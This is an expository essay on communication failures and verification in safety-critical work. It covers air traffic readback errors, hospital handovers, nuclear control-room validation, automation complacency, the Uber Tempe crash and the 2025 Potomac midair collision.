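Marine One, the US president's helicopter, took off from a park near the White House on 4 August 2026 as an Envoy Air jet was leaving Reagan National Airport. Its crew had to call the airport tower three minutes before departure, and the tower would then stop all other departures. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), the tower did not receive the first call at all, and the second was broken and unreadable. The aviation news site Airways gives the times from the investigators' table of communications:

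| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:11:38 | A controller going off duty tells his replacement on the helicopter frequency to expect a VIP flight |
| 14:31:00 | The Marine One crew calls that it is three minutes from liftoff |
| 14:31:43 | The crew asks whether the controller heard; he replies that the transmission was unreadable |
| 14:33:57 | Another controller, on another frequency, clears the jet for take-off |
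| 14:34:03 | Marine One, now in the air, gets through |
| 14:34:34 | The controller tells the Marine One crew about the jet, and the crew sees it |

The first failure was at the "carried" stage. The tower's receivers did not pick up the two early calls, so their words survive only in recordings from a third-party application. FAA technicians later found that the radio site had no adequate line of sight to the park, which the helicopter was using during construction at the White House.

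Both sides had some sign of trouble. The crew's second call shows that they doubted the first had arrived, and the controller knew that someone had sent a message he could not understand. Investigators have not established whether the crew heard his reply, or whether he connected the broken call with the expected flight. The crew also tried to relay the message through a helicopter facility at a nearby military base, but that failed too.

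The jet was cleared six seconds before Marine One got through. The FAA preliminarily estimates that the two aircraft came within 0.82 nautical miles horizontally and about 700 feet vertically. The rule requires 1.5 miles of horizontal separation or 500 feet of vertical separation, so the vertical distance was enough by these figures, which the NTSB is still checking. The jet's crew received a traffic advisory but no resolution advisory.

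One weakness was that departures stopped only if the call arrived. If the call was lost, the controller clearing the jet could not tell that the helicopter was about to leave. A safer rule would keep the helicopter on the ground until the tower had acknowledged the call. A lost call would then delay the helicopter rather than let it take off beside a jet, although a delay may carry its own risks for a presidential flight.

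An earlier message about the radio problem also failed to reach the people who could have fixed it by moving the radio. On 30 July the Marine squadron that flies the helicopter met the tower's staff, who complained that they had not been receiving the three-minute calls. The squadron answered that communications "had been spotty". Both sides understood this and agreed to relay calls if necessary. But the technicians responsible for the radios told investigators that they had no record of any problem with the frequency. Airways concludes that the conversation never became a trouble report.

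The FAA has since moved the radios to the top of the tower, but on 27 August a controller again could not hear Marine One for about a minute, according to The New Indian Express' *White House construction contributed to radio problems*. This time he knew about the problem before the helicopter took off, and he asked the crew of a support helicopter to listen on his behalf. The FAA has also arranged for a coordination centre to notify the tower before each departure from the White House, as AVweb's *FAA Adds Backup Alert for Marine One Departures* describes. This notice should help more than another radio relay would, if it does not depend on the helicopter's own call.

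### Closed-loop communication

In *closed-loop communication*, the receiver repeats a message and the sender checks the repetition. Pilots call the repetition a readback. The sender can catch a misheard instruction this way, but only by listening to the readback. A readback error that the controller does not correct is a *hearback error*. Helmke's *Readback error detection assistant to increase ATM safety and reducing ATCo's workload* gives an example in which a controller tells a crew to descend to flight level 200 and the pilot reads back 220. The controller may miss the error because he expects to hear 200 or is already planning his next call.

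The loop also has gaps that careful listening cannot close. At Tenerife the copilot's readback of the route was correct, and the fatal misunderstanding lay in the words he added. A pilot can also read back the right height and then set the wrong one. In Los Angeles Times' *Army identifies systemic failures behind D.C. midair collision* (2026)|

 report on the 2025 collision near Washington, an Army general names two broken radio transmissions as the most important contributing factor, and no readback can repair words that never arrived.

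Several studies have measured how often the loop fails. Kim Cardosi analysed recordings from US en-route centres (1993) and control towers (1994) for the FAA, and Morrow, Lee and Rodvold (1993) studied US approach control. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, cite these results and add their own from Iceland:

| Study | Sample | Exchanges with a readback error | Errors the controller missed |
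|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi (1993) | 48 hours, en-route centres | About 1% | 10% |
| Cardosi (1994) | 49 hours, towers | About 1% | 37% |
| Morrow and colleagues (1993) | Routine traffic, approach control | Not comparable | 50% |
| Helmke and colleagues | 7.7 hours of speech, Icelandic airspace, July to September 2020 | 4% | 22% |

If 1% of readbacks are wrong and controllers miss 10% of those, one exchange in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error. If they miss half, it is one in 200. The Icelandic figure of 4% looks worse than the American ones partly because it covers more kinds of error. Of the 87 cases, 51% were missing readbacks and only 12% were classed simply as wrong readbacks. Many cases were also harmless, since a pilot who writes down the wrong frequency usually finds out and calls back.

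The American studies are more than 30 years old, so their rates may not hold today. The common claim that readback anomalies play a part in about 80% of aviation incidents needs even more care. It appears in the abstract of *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), but the survey cited for it covers miscommunication of every kind, not only wrong readbacks.

### Software that listens for readback errors

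Speech recognition can compare each instruction with its readback and alert the controller to a difference. Helmke and colleagues tested such software on the Icelandic recordings. It detected 71 of the 87 errors (82%) but also gave 145 false alerts, about one for every three minutes of speech. False alerts made up 67% of all its alerts.

In a separate test in May 2022, six controllers acted out exchanges, and only 13% of the alerts were false. As with the sepsis alerts, the base rate explains the difference. Two thirds of the acted exchanges contained an error, compared with 4% of the real ones. The software flagged about 7% of the correct exchanges in the real recordings, a smaller share than the 24% it flagged in the acted ones.

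The software's errors came mainly from misinterpreting what people meant. When the researchers gave it perfect transcripts, 58% of alerts were still false. When they also gave it the correct meaning of every sentence, the figure fell to 18%. Pilots shorten their readbacks, and a phrase such as "rapax at zero eight three eight or later" can mean either a time limit at a waypoint or a condition on a climb.

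Helmke and colleagues compare the software's 82% detection rate with the 50% to 63% that controllers achieve. Those controller figures come from approach control and towers, but the test used en-route recordings, and the same paper cites a rate of 90% for en-route controllers. The software would therefore be a poor replacement for an en-route controller, but it could catch errors the controller misses. Controllers left about 19 of the 87 errors uncorrected. If the software caught 82% of those, about 16 of its 216 alerts, or one in 14, would be useful. It might catch fewer, because a noisy call is hard for both the controller and the software.

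Newer systems use language models. Deng and colleagues report 91% accuracy in sorting readbacks on a partly synthetic dataset. If a system correctly classified 91% of correct readbacks and 91% of wrong ones, and 4% of readbacks were wrong, as in Iceland, about 70% of its alerts would be false.

An overall score can also hide which errors a system makes. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, asked 40 controllers how serious it would be to miss each kind of information, and weighted the items accordingly. If the missed items carry a share $s$ of the total weight, an ordinary weighted score is $1 - s$. Their stricter score is roughly

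$$10^{-5s}$$

In one example, a model changes "descend flight level 240" to 250 but gets everything else right. Its output gets a standard score of 0.68 and a stricter score of 0.02. Confusing Singapore's ground controller with its tower lowers the stricter score much less, to 0.39. Across 200 outputs, the stricter score had a correlation of 0.68 with controllers' own ratings, compared with 0.44 for the standard score.

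Chang and colleagues' test of readbacks uses 1,000 constructed examples, 700 of which contain an error. They tested eight models, and all of them looked more reliable on standard scores than on a stricter one. They warn that the test cannot show whether a system is ready for use. A buyer would need to run a trial on continuous live traffic, count the false alerts per hour, and have controllers decide which true alerts were worth having.

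### Miscommunication in formal models

A model checker can search for ways a communication procedure can fail. Bass, Bolton and colleagues extended the task models described earlier to cover several people talking to one another. In *Model Checking Human–Human Communication Protocols Using Task Models and Miscommunication Generation* (2015), Bolton then had the program generate the miscommunications itself. At each message, the listener may receive the right information, the wrong information or none, and the analyst limits how many miscommunications can occur. In his example, a controller clears an aircraft's two pilots to a new heading, and the search checks whether the aircraft always ends up on the heading the controller intended. Pan and Bolton (2018) later combined miscommunications with mistakes in people's actions.

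A small model of a height clearance shows what such a search can find. The controller gives a flight level, the pilot reads it back, and the controller corrects any error he hears. The crew takes silence to mean that the readback was right. The property is that the crew always ends up with the level that the controller gave:

$$G\,(\text{exchange over} \rightarrow \text{crew's level} = \text{cleared level})$$

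With one miscommunication, the property holds. If the pilot mishears 200 as 220, the controller hears the mistake and corrects it. With two, the search finds two kinds of counterexample:

1. The pilot mishears 200 as 220 and reads back 220, and the controller hears 200.
2. The pilot mishears 200 as 220 and reads back 220. The controller notices and corrects him, but another crew's call blocks the correction. The crew hears no objection and goes to 220.

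A rule that the crew must wait for the controller to say "correct" removes the second counterexample, because silence no longer counts as agreement. The rule doesn't remove the first counterexample, and it adds a transmission to every exchange, which makes overlaps more likely on a busy frequency. The model doesn't include this effect, so a designer would have to measure it in a simulation.

"Safe against one miscommunication" also offers less assurance than it seems to, because the two errors in the first counterexample are not independent. If the crew usually descends to 220 at that point, both the pilot and the controller may expect to hear 220, which would make both errors more likely.

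### Handovers in hospitals

Hospital doctors pass on warnings when one shift hands its patients to the next. I-PASS is a handover programme named after its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver. The last part is a readback, in which the incoming doctor summarises what they have heard.

Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, introduced I-PASS for trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. They compared 10,740 admissions before and after:

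| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, which is about one fewer case of harm for every 71 admissions. Handovers took no longer, at about two and a half minutes per patient. Unpreventable harm (last row) hardly changed, which suggests that staff weren't simply recording fewer incidents after the change. If they had been, it should have fallen by a similar proportion.

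The study had no control group, so other improvements during the same months could explain part of the effect. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation and a publicity campaign, so the results do not show how much the readback contributed.

Later studies mostly found similar results but used weaker measures of harm. Starmer and colleagues (2023) followed the programme in 32 hospitals, including departments for adults, and found that reports of harm related to handovers fell by 47%. The reports came from doctors who knew about the programme. Parent and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial of a version of I-PASS in eight intensive care units. Fewer doctors and nurses said that a poor handover had left them unprepared, but patients did not leave intensive care any sooner. The evidence that I-PASS improves communication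 is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much harm it prevents elsewhere.

### Speaking up

None of these methods helps if the person who notices a danger says nothing. Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members of a European airline about situations in which they felt they should speak up. The crew members had stayed silent in about half of those situations, often because they did not want to damage a working relationship.

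People who do speak up may soften their warning until it is easy to ignore. Charlotte Linde, a linguist who later worked with Clancey on the Überlingen study, examined cockpit conversations from accidents and simulator flights. She found in 1988 that crew members softened their language more when speaking to a superior, and that softened suggestions were more likely to fail.

Training people to speak up has had mixed results. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught 40 trainee anaesthetists the "two-challenge rule", under which a person who gets no good answer to a concern raises it again and then acts or calls for help. In a second simulated case, the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more clearly. But the second case followed soon after the teaching, and the study had no control group. In a randomised experiment with 71 qualified anaesthetists, Raemer and colleagues (2016)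 found no significant difference in speaking up between those who had attended a workshop on it and those who had not. A training record is therefore poor evidence that staff will challenge a superior.

Evaluators can test this directly by having a senior person make a planned mistake in a simulator and recording who speaks, how soon, in what words and whether the senior person changes course. At Tenerife, about 50 seconds before the flight engineer's question, the same captain began to move the throttles forward. The copilot told him that they did not have a clearance yet, and he stopped. The copilot stated a fact that gave the captain something to do, whereas the flight engineer asked a question that the captain could answer with one word.

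## Testing whether operators notice and recover

A simulator session with one planned mistake shows whether a crew member will challenge a senior colleague. To test the whole work system, a verifier has to let a full crew do its normal job with the real displays, alerts and procedures, then make something fail and see whether the crew notices and recovers in time.

The nuclear industry has a detailed procedure for this, called *integrated system validation*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it in NUREG-0711 (2012), its guide to reviewing how well a plant's design suits the people who run it. The guide refers readers to an earlier report, *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997), for more on how a test can mislead.

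### Planning the test

A new control room may have thousands of displays and controls, so testers test a sample of situations. The NRC wants the sample to cover normal operation, accidents, and failures of the automation and the alarm displays, including cases where a single cause disables several of them during an accident. It should also include sudden changes from quiet to busy, and situations designed to make people err. The sample should not consist mostly of scenarios that everyone expects to end well, scenarios that are easy to set up, or textbook accidents that match the written procedures, because these would make the design look better than it is.

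The crews should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers. The NRC rules out anyone from the design organisation, anyone who took part in an earlier evaluation, and crews chosen for their skill. The people running the test must never have worked on the design, although they may belong to the same company.

Testers should also include the smallest crew that the plant allows on a shift. They need to find out how many people are actually working in the room, since a test with Zurich's two rostered controllers would have missed the practice of leaving one alone at night.

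The simulator has to reproduce the whole room, including its noise and the displays a scenario does not need, because both can distract people. Testers play the staff outside the room and answer the telephone from a script, so every crew gets the same amount of help.

### A leak without an alarm

One of the NRC's examples of a difficult diagnosis is also a good test of how operators handle an alert that fails silently. In a pressurised water reactor, radioactive water flows through thin tubes in a steam generator and heats clean water outside them. If a tube breaks, the main sign is radiation on the clean side. If the radiation monitors there have failed, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes.

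Testers could freeze the monitors at a normal reading, wait ten minutes, and then break a tube. They might measure the crew's response like this, with invented time limits:

| Stage | What the testers record | Limit after the break |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | First remark or action about the changing levels | 5 minutes |
| Communication | A technician receives a correct request for a water sample and repeats it back | 10 minutes |
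| Diagnosis | The crew names a broken tube and the right steam generator | 20 minutes |
| Recovery | The crew isolates that steam generator | 30 minutes |

Setting a separate time limit for each step shows where a crew loses time. A crew that takes 18 minutes to notice the leak may still isolate the generator after 29 minutes, but with almost no time to spare.

Testers have to set the limits in advance, because anyone who has seen the results will be tempted to choose limits that the crews met. The NRC also asks for the basis of each limit, which may be an engineering calculation, the performance of one or more existing control rooms, or expert judgement. Testers use some measures to decide whether the design passes, and others, such as workload, only to help explain why a crew did well or badly.

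The table leaves out whether the crew ever realises the monitors are dead. A crew could deal with the leak, go on trusting the monitors, and miss the next leak. I would make noticing the dead monitors a fifth measure with its own limit.

If a crew fails a measure that decides the result, the company has to resolve the problem before the design is accepted. Suppose one crew in six mistakes a falling level for a gauge fault. Retraining that crew would be the cheapest fix, but the NRC requires the company to consider whether the failure points to a broader problem, and whether several small problems add up to a serious one. If the display makes slow changes hard to see, the other five crews may have been luckier. After changing the display, testers should run the scenario again with crews who have not seen it, and check that the change has not caused new problems.

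### Why people miss rare events

In a wartime study of radar watching, published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps. They had to report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the later half hours, although the jumps were no harder to see.

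People are more likely to miss a problem when problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a target, as airport screeners do. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Noticing a problem is therefore easier in a simulator session where something always goes wrong than on an ordinary shift.

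People also rely too much on automation that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a simple flight simulation with two manual tasks, while automation monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people caught about 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability switched between high and low, they caught about 82%. People with no manual tasks caught nearly all of them. This suggests that the others had moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, which was reasonable much of the time.

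More reliable automation can bring a smaller gain than expected if operators miss a larger share of its failures. Suppose automation fails in 1 of every 100 dangerous situations and the operator misses 20% of those failures, so 2 situations in 1,000 go uncorrected. A new version fails in only 1 of 1,000, but the operator misses 60% of its failures, so 0.6 in 1,000 go uncorrected. The new version fails a tenth as often, but the number of uncorrected situations falls only about threefold.

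Finally, people lose skills that they no longer use. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation off. Their hand-flying was mostly sound, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

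### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and video:

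| Seconds before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
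| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency but holds back braking | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph | |

The sensors detected the woman early enough. But the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

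Uber had programmed the car to hold back braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, because a false alarm could have caused a needless violent manoeuvre. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave her no alert. After that second, the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent the collision. The software was designed to slow the car only gradually in that case, although hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and at 44 mph the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop, so even an instant reaction would have been too late.

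The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the automation's status, but its data showed she was not using it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, which would probably have been enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

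The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The finding about the operator is fair, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Her training had included dummy pedestrians on a closed course, but that showed only that operators could react to a pedestrian they were expecting.

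Two other checks were no longer in place when the crash happened. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one, because the tablet made it easier to take notes on the car's behaviour. Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

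Uber also had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and mostly did so after somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

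Uber's main safeguard was its assumption that operators would be watching the road, which it could have tested without waiting for an emergency. It already had the recordings. A few hours of video from randomly chosen trips would have shown what share of the time operators looked away and how long their longest glances lasted.

### Experiments on people who supervise AI

A test team is better off measuring glances in its own vehicles than using a figure from elsewhere, because results do not carry over easily from one car to another. Vasta and Biondi (2025) carried out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because studies of drivers who supervise partial automation had given mixed results. Some found a marked increase in glances away from the road. Some found unsuitable levels of mental workload, while others found about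 the same workload as in manual driving.

Experiments in medicine can control when the AI is wrong. Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, into two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice on every case. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group's scores fell by about twice as much on the other three.

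Experience only partly protects operators from following wrong automated advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 45%.

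In both experiments, the advice was wrong more often than anyone would accept from a real product. People who notice this may become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work, so a rare error could have a larger effect in practice. On the other hand, a doctor with a real patient can order another test or ask a colleague, which the written cases did not allow.

### Whether more automation makes its failures harder to handle

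Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out. A system has a higher *degree of automation* when automation takes over later stages or does more at each stage. According to the "lumberjack effect", a higher degree of automation helps more while the automation works and hurts more when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Higher degrees of automation correlated with better human performance while the automation worked (average correlation about +0.51), and with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (about −0.34). The harm seemed most likely when the automation chose the action instead of only analysing information.

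*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment with simulated weapons. A computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer decided when to fire. Pilots who made that decision responded faster in a separate monitoring task than those under full automation. This shows a benefit of keeping people involved, but not how well they cope when the automation fails.

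Few of the 18 experiments used professionals in realistic settings. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) therefore tested the claim with expert operators in a full nuclear control room simulator. The operators worked through procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and by the researchers' measure it improved their awareness of the situation. In an earlier paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, the two researchers had questioned whether such scales of automation help designers at all.

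Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant did not close, but the computer support for the procedures kept working. Working support should help a crew deal with a broken valve, so we can learn little from this result about what happens when the support itself gives a wrong step. They also argue that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were at that moment. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Operators did, however, report feeling more out of touch as automation increased.

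I find the objection about the valve convincing, but it doesn't show that the original claim is true. It means the claim still lacks a good test on professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex workplaces. A validation team can't settle the dispute, but it can avoid the same problem by including scenarios in which the automation itself fails. In the steam generator example, the computerised procedures could skip a step in a second scenario.

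Wickens and colleagues also suspect that eight crews in each condition were too few. If one crew in five would fail to handle a fault, there is a 17% chance that all eight crews would handle it.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that crews fail to recover in a proportion $p$ of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, testers need that chance to be no more than 5%:

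$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p$ = 5%, this gives 58.4, so testers need 59 trials. A system with a failure rate of 5% would get through 59 trials without a failure only about one time in 20. Allowing a single failure makes the test considerably longer:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
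|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

As a rule of thumb, $n$ trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, too many to run with real crews. Simulated operators could complete that many, but the result would depend on the modeller's assumptions about how people react.

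If a crew fails in the 40th trial and the designers change the display, the 39 earlier successes are evidence only about the old design. The team has to start the trials again unless it can show that the change makes no difference to the earlier results.

### Why real trials count for less

The formula assumes that every trial is a fresh draw from ordinary work. Control room tests break that assumption because they use a few crews many times. Suppose that six crews each do ten trials and none fails. If crews differ in ability, ten successes by a good crew mostly confirm that it is a good crew. A common correction for $m$ trials per crew is

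$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar the results of one crew are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). For the 60 trials, it gives roughly:

| Similarity $\rho$ | Effective number of trials | Failure rate that testers can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | Above 5% |
| 0.1 | 32 | Above 9% |
| 0.3 | 16 | Above 17% |
| 1 | 6 | Above 39% |

Estimating $\rho$ requires some crews to fail, so a test without failures can't show which row applies. The testers have to take $\rho$ from other studies or assume the worst case.

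Repeated trials also remove the surprise. A crew that has found one set of frozen monitors will check the monitors in the next session. If testers want to measure how crews respond to an unexpected failure, only each crew's first such failure counts fully. The six crews then provide six trials instead of 60, so the last row of the table applies.

Even the first failure is partly expected, because people who come to a simulator for a test know that something will probably go wrong. Suppose that crews miss a failure 2% of the time in the simulator and 15% of the time on an ordinary night. The chance of 59 trials without a miss is $0.98^{59}$, or about 30%. The testers could then correctly report a miss rate below 5% for crews who expect trouble, but that rate would not apply to an ordinary night. More trials would make the simulator estimate more precise without fixing this problem.

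The NRC lists further ways a test can influence participants, who may want the new control room to succeed, try to give the testers the results they seem to want, or work harder because someone is watching. Testers may also give small hints without meaning to. Standard instructions and training for the testers reduce these effects. Testers could also run long sessions in which nothing fails, vary the time of the failure, and ask crews afterwards what they had expected, though none of these measures can reproduce the experience of working many uneventful night shifts in a row.

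With so few crews, a validation is much better at finding common problems than at ruling out rare ones. A test with six crews has an 88% chance of revealing a problem that would defeat 30% of crews, but only a 26% chance of revealing one that would defeat 5%.

Recording times as well as passes gets more out of a small test. Suppose that eight crews isolate the leaking steam generator after 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes. If such times follow a normal distribution, a standard table for eight measurements gives a factor of 3.19, and

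$$20 + 3.19 \times 2.5 \approx 28 \text{ minutes}$$

The testers can then say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of similar crews would finish within 28 minutes, just under the 30-minute limit. If they counted only passes, eight successes would let them rule out only failure rates above 31%. The NRC also asks for a margin of error, because performance may vary more in the plant than in the test.

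The result depends mostly on the assumption about the distribution. That assumption is reasonable for crews who follow the same path at different speeds. But a crew that mistakes the leak for a faulty gauge may take an hour longer than the others, and eight crews who all made the right diagnosis provide no information about the length of that delay.

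## Monitoring a system in service

A validation test describes a work system as it was during the test. Afterwards, airlines add flights, managers change rosters, technicians replace equipment, and staff find quicker ways to do things. Each change may be small and sensible, but after a few years the system in use may no longer be the one that passed. Verifiers therefore need to list the conditions their result depends on, such as the heaviest traffic tested, the smallest crew, and the alerts that must be on. Monitoring means checking that those conditions still hold in ordinary work, and also counting near misses in case the list is incomplete.

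### Who reviews which signal

Each signal needs an owner, a deadline and a point at which somebody has to verify again. The limits below are illustrative, and each industry would have to set its own:

| Signal | Who reviews it | How soon | When to verify again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned change of equipment, route, staffing or procedure | The manager who wants it, with a verifier | Before the change | It alters a condition on the list |
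| Traffic and staffing | Operations manager | Monthly | Traffic exceeds the heaviest load tested, or a shift runs below the smallest crew tested |
| Alert off or not working | Shift supervisor | Same shift | Its users did not know, or it is off more often than the verifiers assumed |
| Near misses | Safety analysts from every organisation involved | Serious ones within a day, rates monthly | The rate passes a limit set at approval, or clearly rises |
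| Work practice | Observers from outside the workplace | Every three months | People regularly skip a step that a test or proof relied on |
| Hazard reports from staff | A named manager with the authority to remove the hazard | First answer in a week, decision with reasons in a month | The report describes a danger that nobody has verified against |

Verifying a system again seldom requires repeating every check. If traffic has grown, the workload simulation and the crew tests need repeating, but the search for alarms that mask each other does not. Until the new checks are finished, the operator should limit the danger by returning to conditions that the old result covers, for example by accepting fewer flights or closing a route.

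### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on both aircraft died. The main source is the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), which the agency sent to the FAA and the Army in February 2026.

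The helicopter was flying south on Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a ceiling of 200 feet. The jet was approaching runway 1 from the south when the controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead, which brought it in across the river.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet, but the word "circling" does not reach them |
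| Shortly after | The helicopter's instructor says he has the traffic in sight and asks for visual separation; the controller approves |
| 26 | A conflict alert, the American counterpart of STCA, starts in the tower |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight |
| 19 | TCAS gives the jet's crew a traffic advisory (TA) |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a helicopter pilot presses the transmit button and blocks the words |
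| 15 | The instructor again says he has an aircraft in sight, and the controller approves again |
| 1 | The jet's crew sees the helicopter |

Under *visual separation*, a pilot who sees another aircraft takes over the job of keeping clear of it, and no minimum distance applies. The jet was one of five aircraft approaching in the dark when the instructor first said he saw it, and he was probably looking at a different one.

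### Dangers that nobody noticed

A helicopter at Route 4's maximum altitude over the east bank had at most about 75 feet of vertical separation from a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. Because that approach descends at 3 degrees, the separation would fall to zero about 1,400 feet closer to the runway.

The error in the helicopter's altimeter reading used up the remaining margin. Investigators tested three other helicopters from the same battalion and concluded that the crew probably saw a height about 100 feet too low. Several errors had added up, though each was within its permitted tolerance and nothing was broken. A pilot whose altimeter read exactly 200 feet would have been at about 300 feet, 25 feet above the jet's path at the bank. The collision happened at 278 feet.

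The NTSB examined 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 from January 2024 to January 2025 and found that 260 had gone above the route's ceiling at some point. Three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed that staying below the ceiling kept them clear of airliners. The FAA said it had never designed the routes to do that.

The collision alerts gave the least help on the most dangerous part of the route. TCAS gives no resolution advisories (RAs) below 900 feet during a descent, and the jet was at about 450 feet, so its crew received only the traffic advisory (TA). The airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a TA alone, and they were busy turning onto the final approach. Many of the airline's pilots whom investigators interviewed did not know the height below which RAs stop.

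The helicopter had no built-in traffic alert. Its pilots carried tablets with an app that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision, but they rarely looked at tablets when flying low, and their helmets could not receive the app's sound.

Another fault had gone unnoticed since April 2023, when the Army installed a new transponder in the helicopter. The transponder should have broadcast the helicopter's position by ADS-B, a system in which aircraft transmit their location to anyone with a receiver. Wrong settings prevented this, but the transponder looked normal to its users, and no regular inspection would have found the error. The NTSB concludes that the fault did not contribute to the collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet could not receive ADS-B.

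### Warnings that did not get through

One controller was handling both aircraft, but airplanes and helicopters used separate radio frequencies, so both crews could hear him but not each other. On a shared frequency, the helicopter crew would have heard the jet's crew accept runway 33 and read back their landing clearance.

When more crews share a frequency, they hear more irrelevant calls and more calls overlap. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate the benefits and risks of sharing a frequency when one controller handles both kinds of traffic. It also asked for technology that alerts pilots or controllers when two transmissions have blocked each other. The controller could not know that "pass behind" had been lost, and the instructor's answer sounded like agreement.

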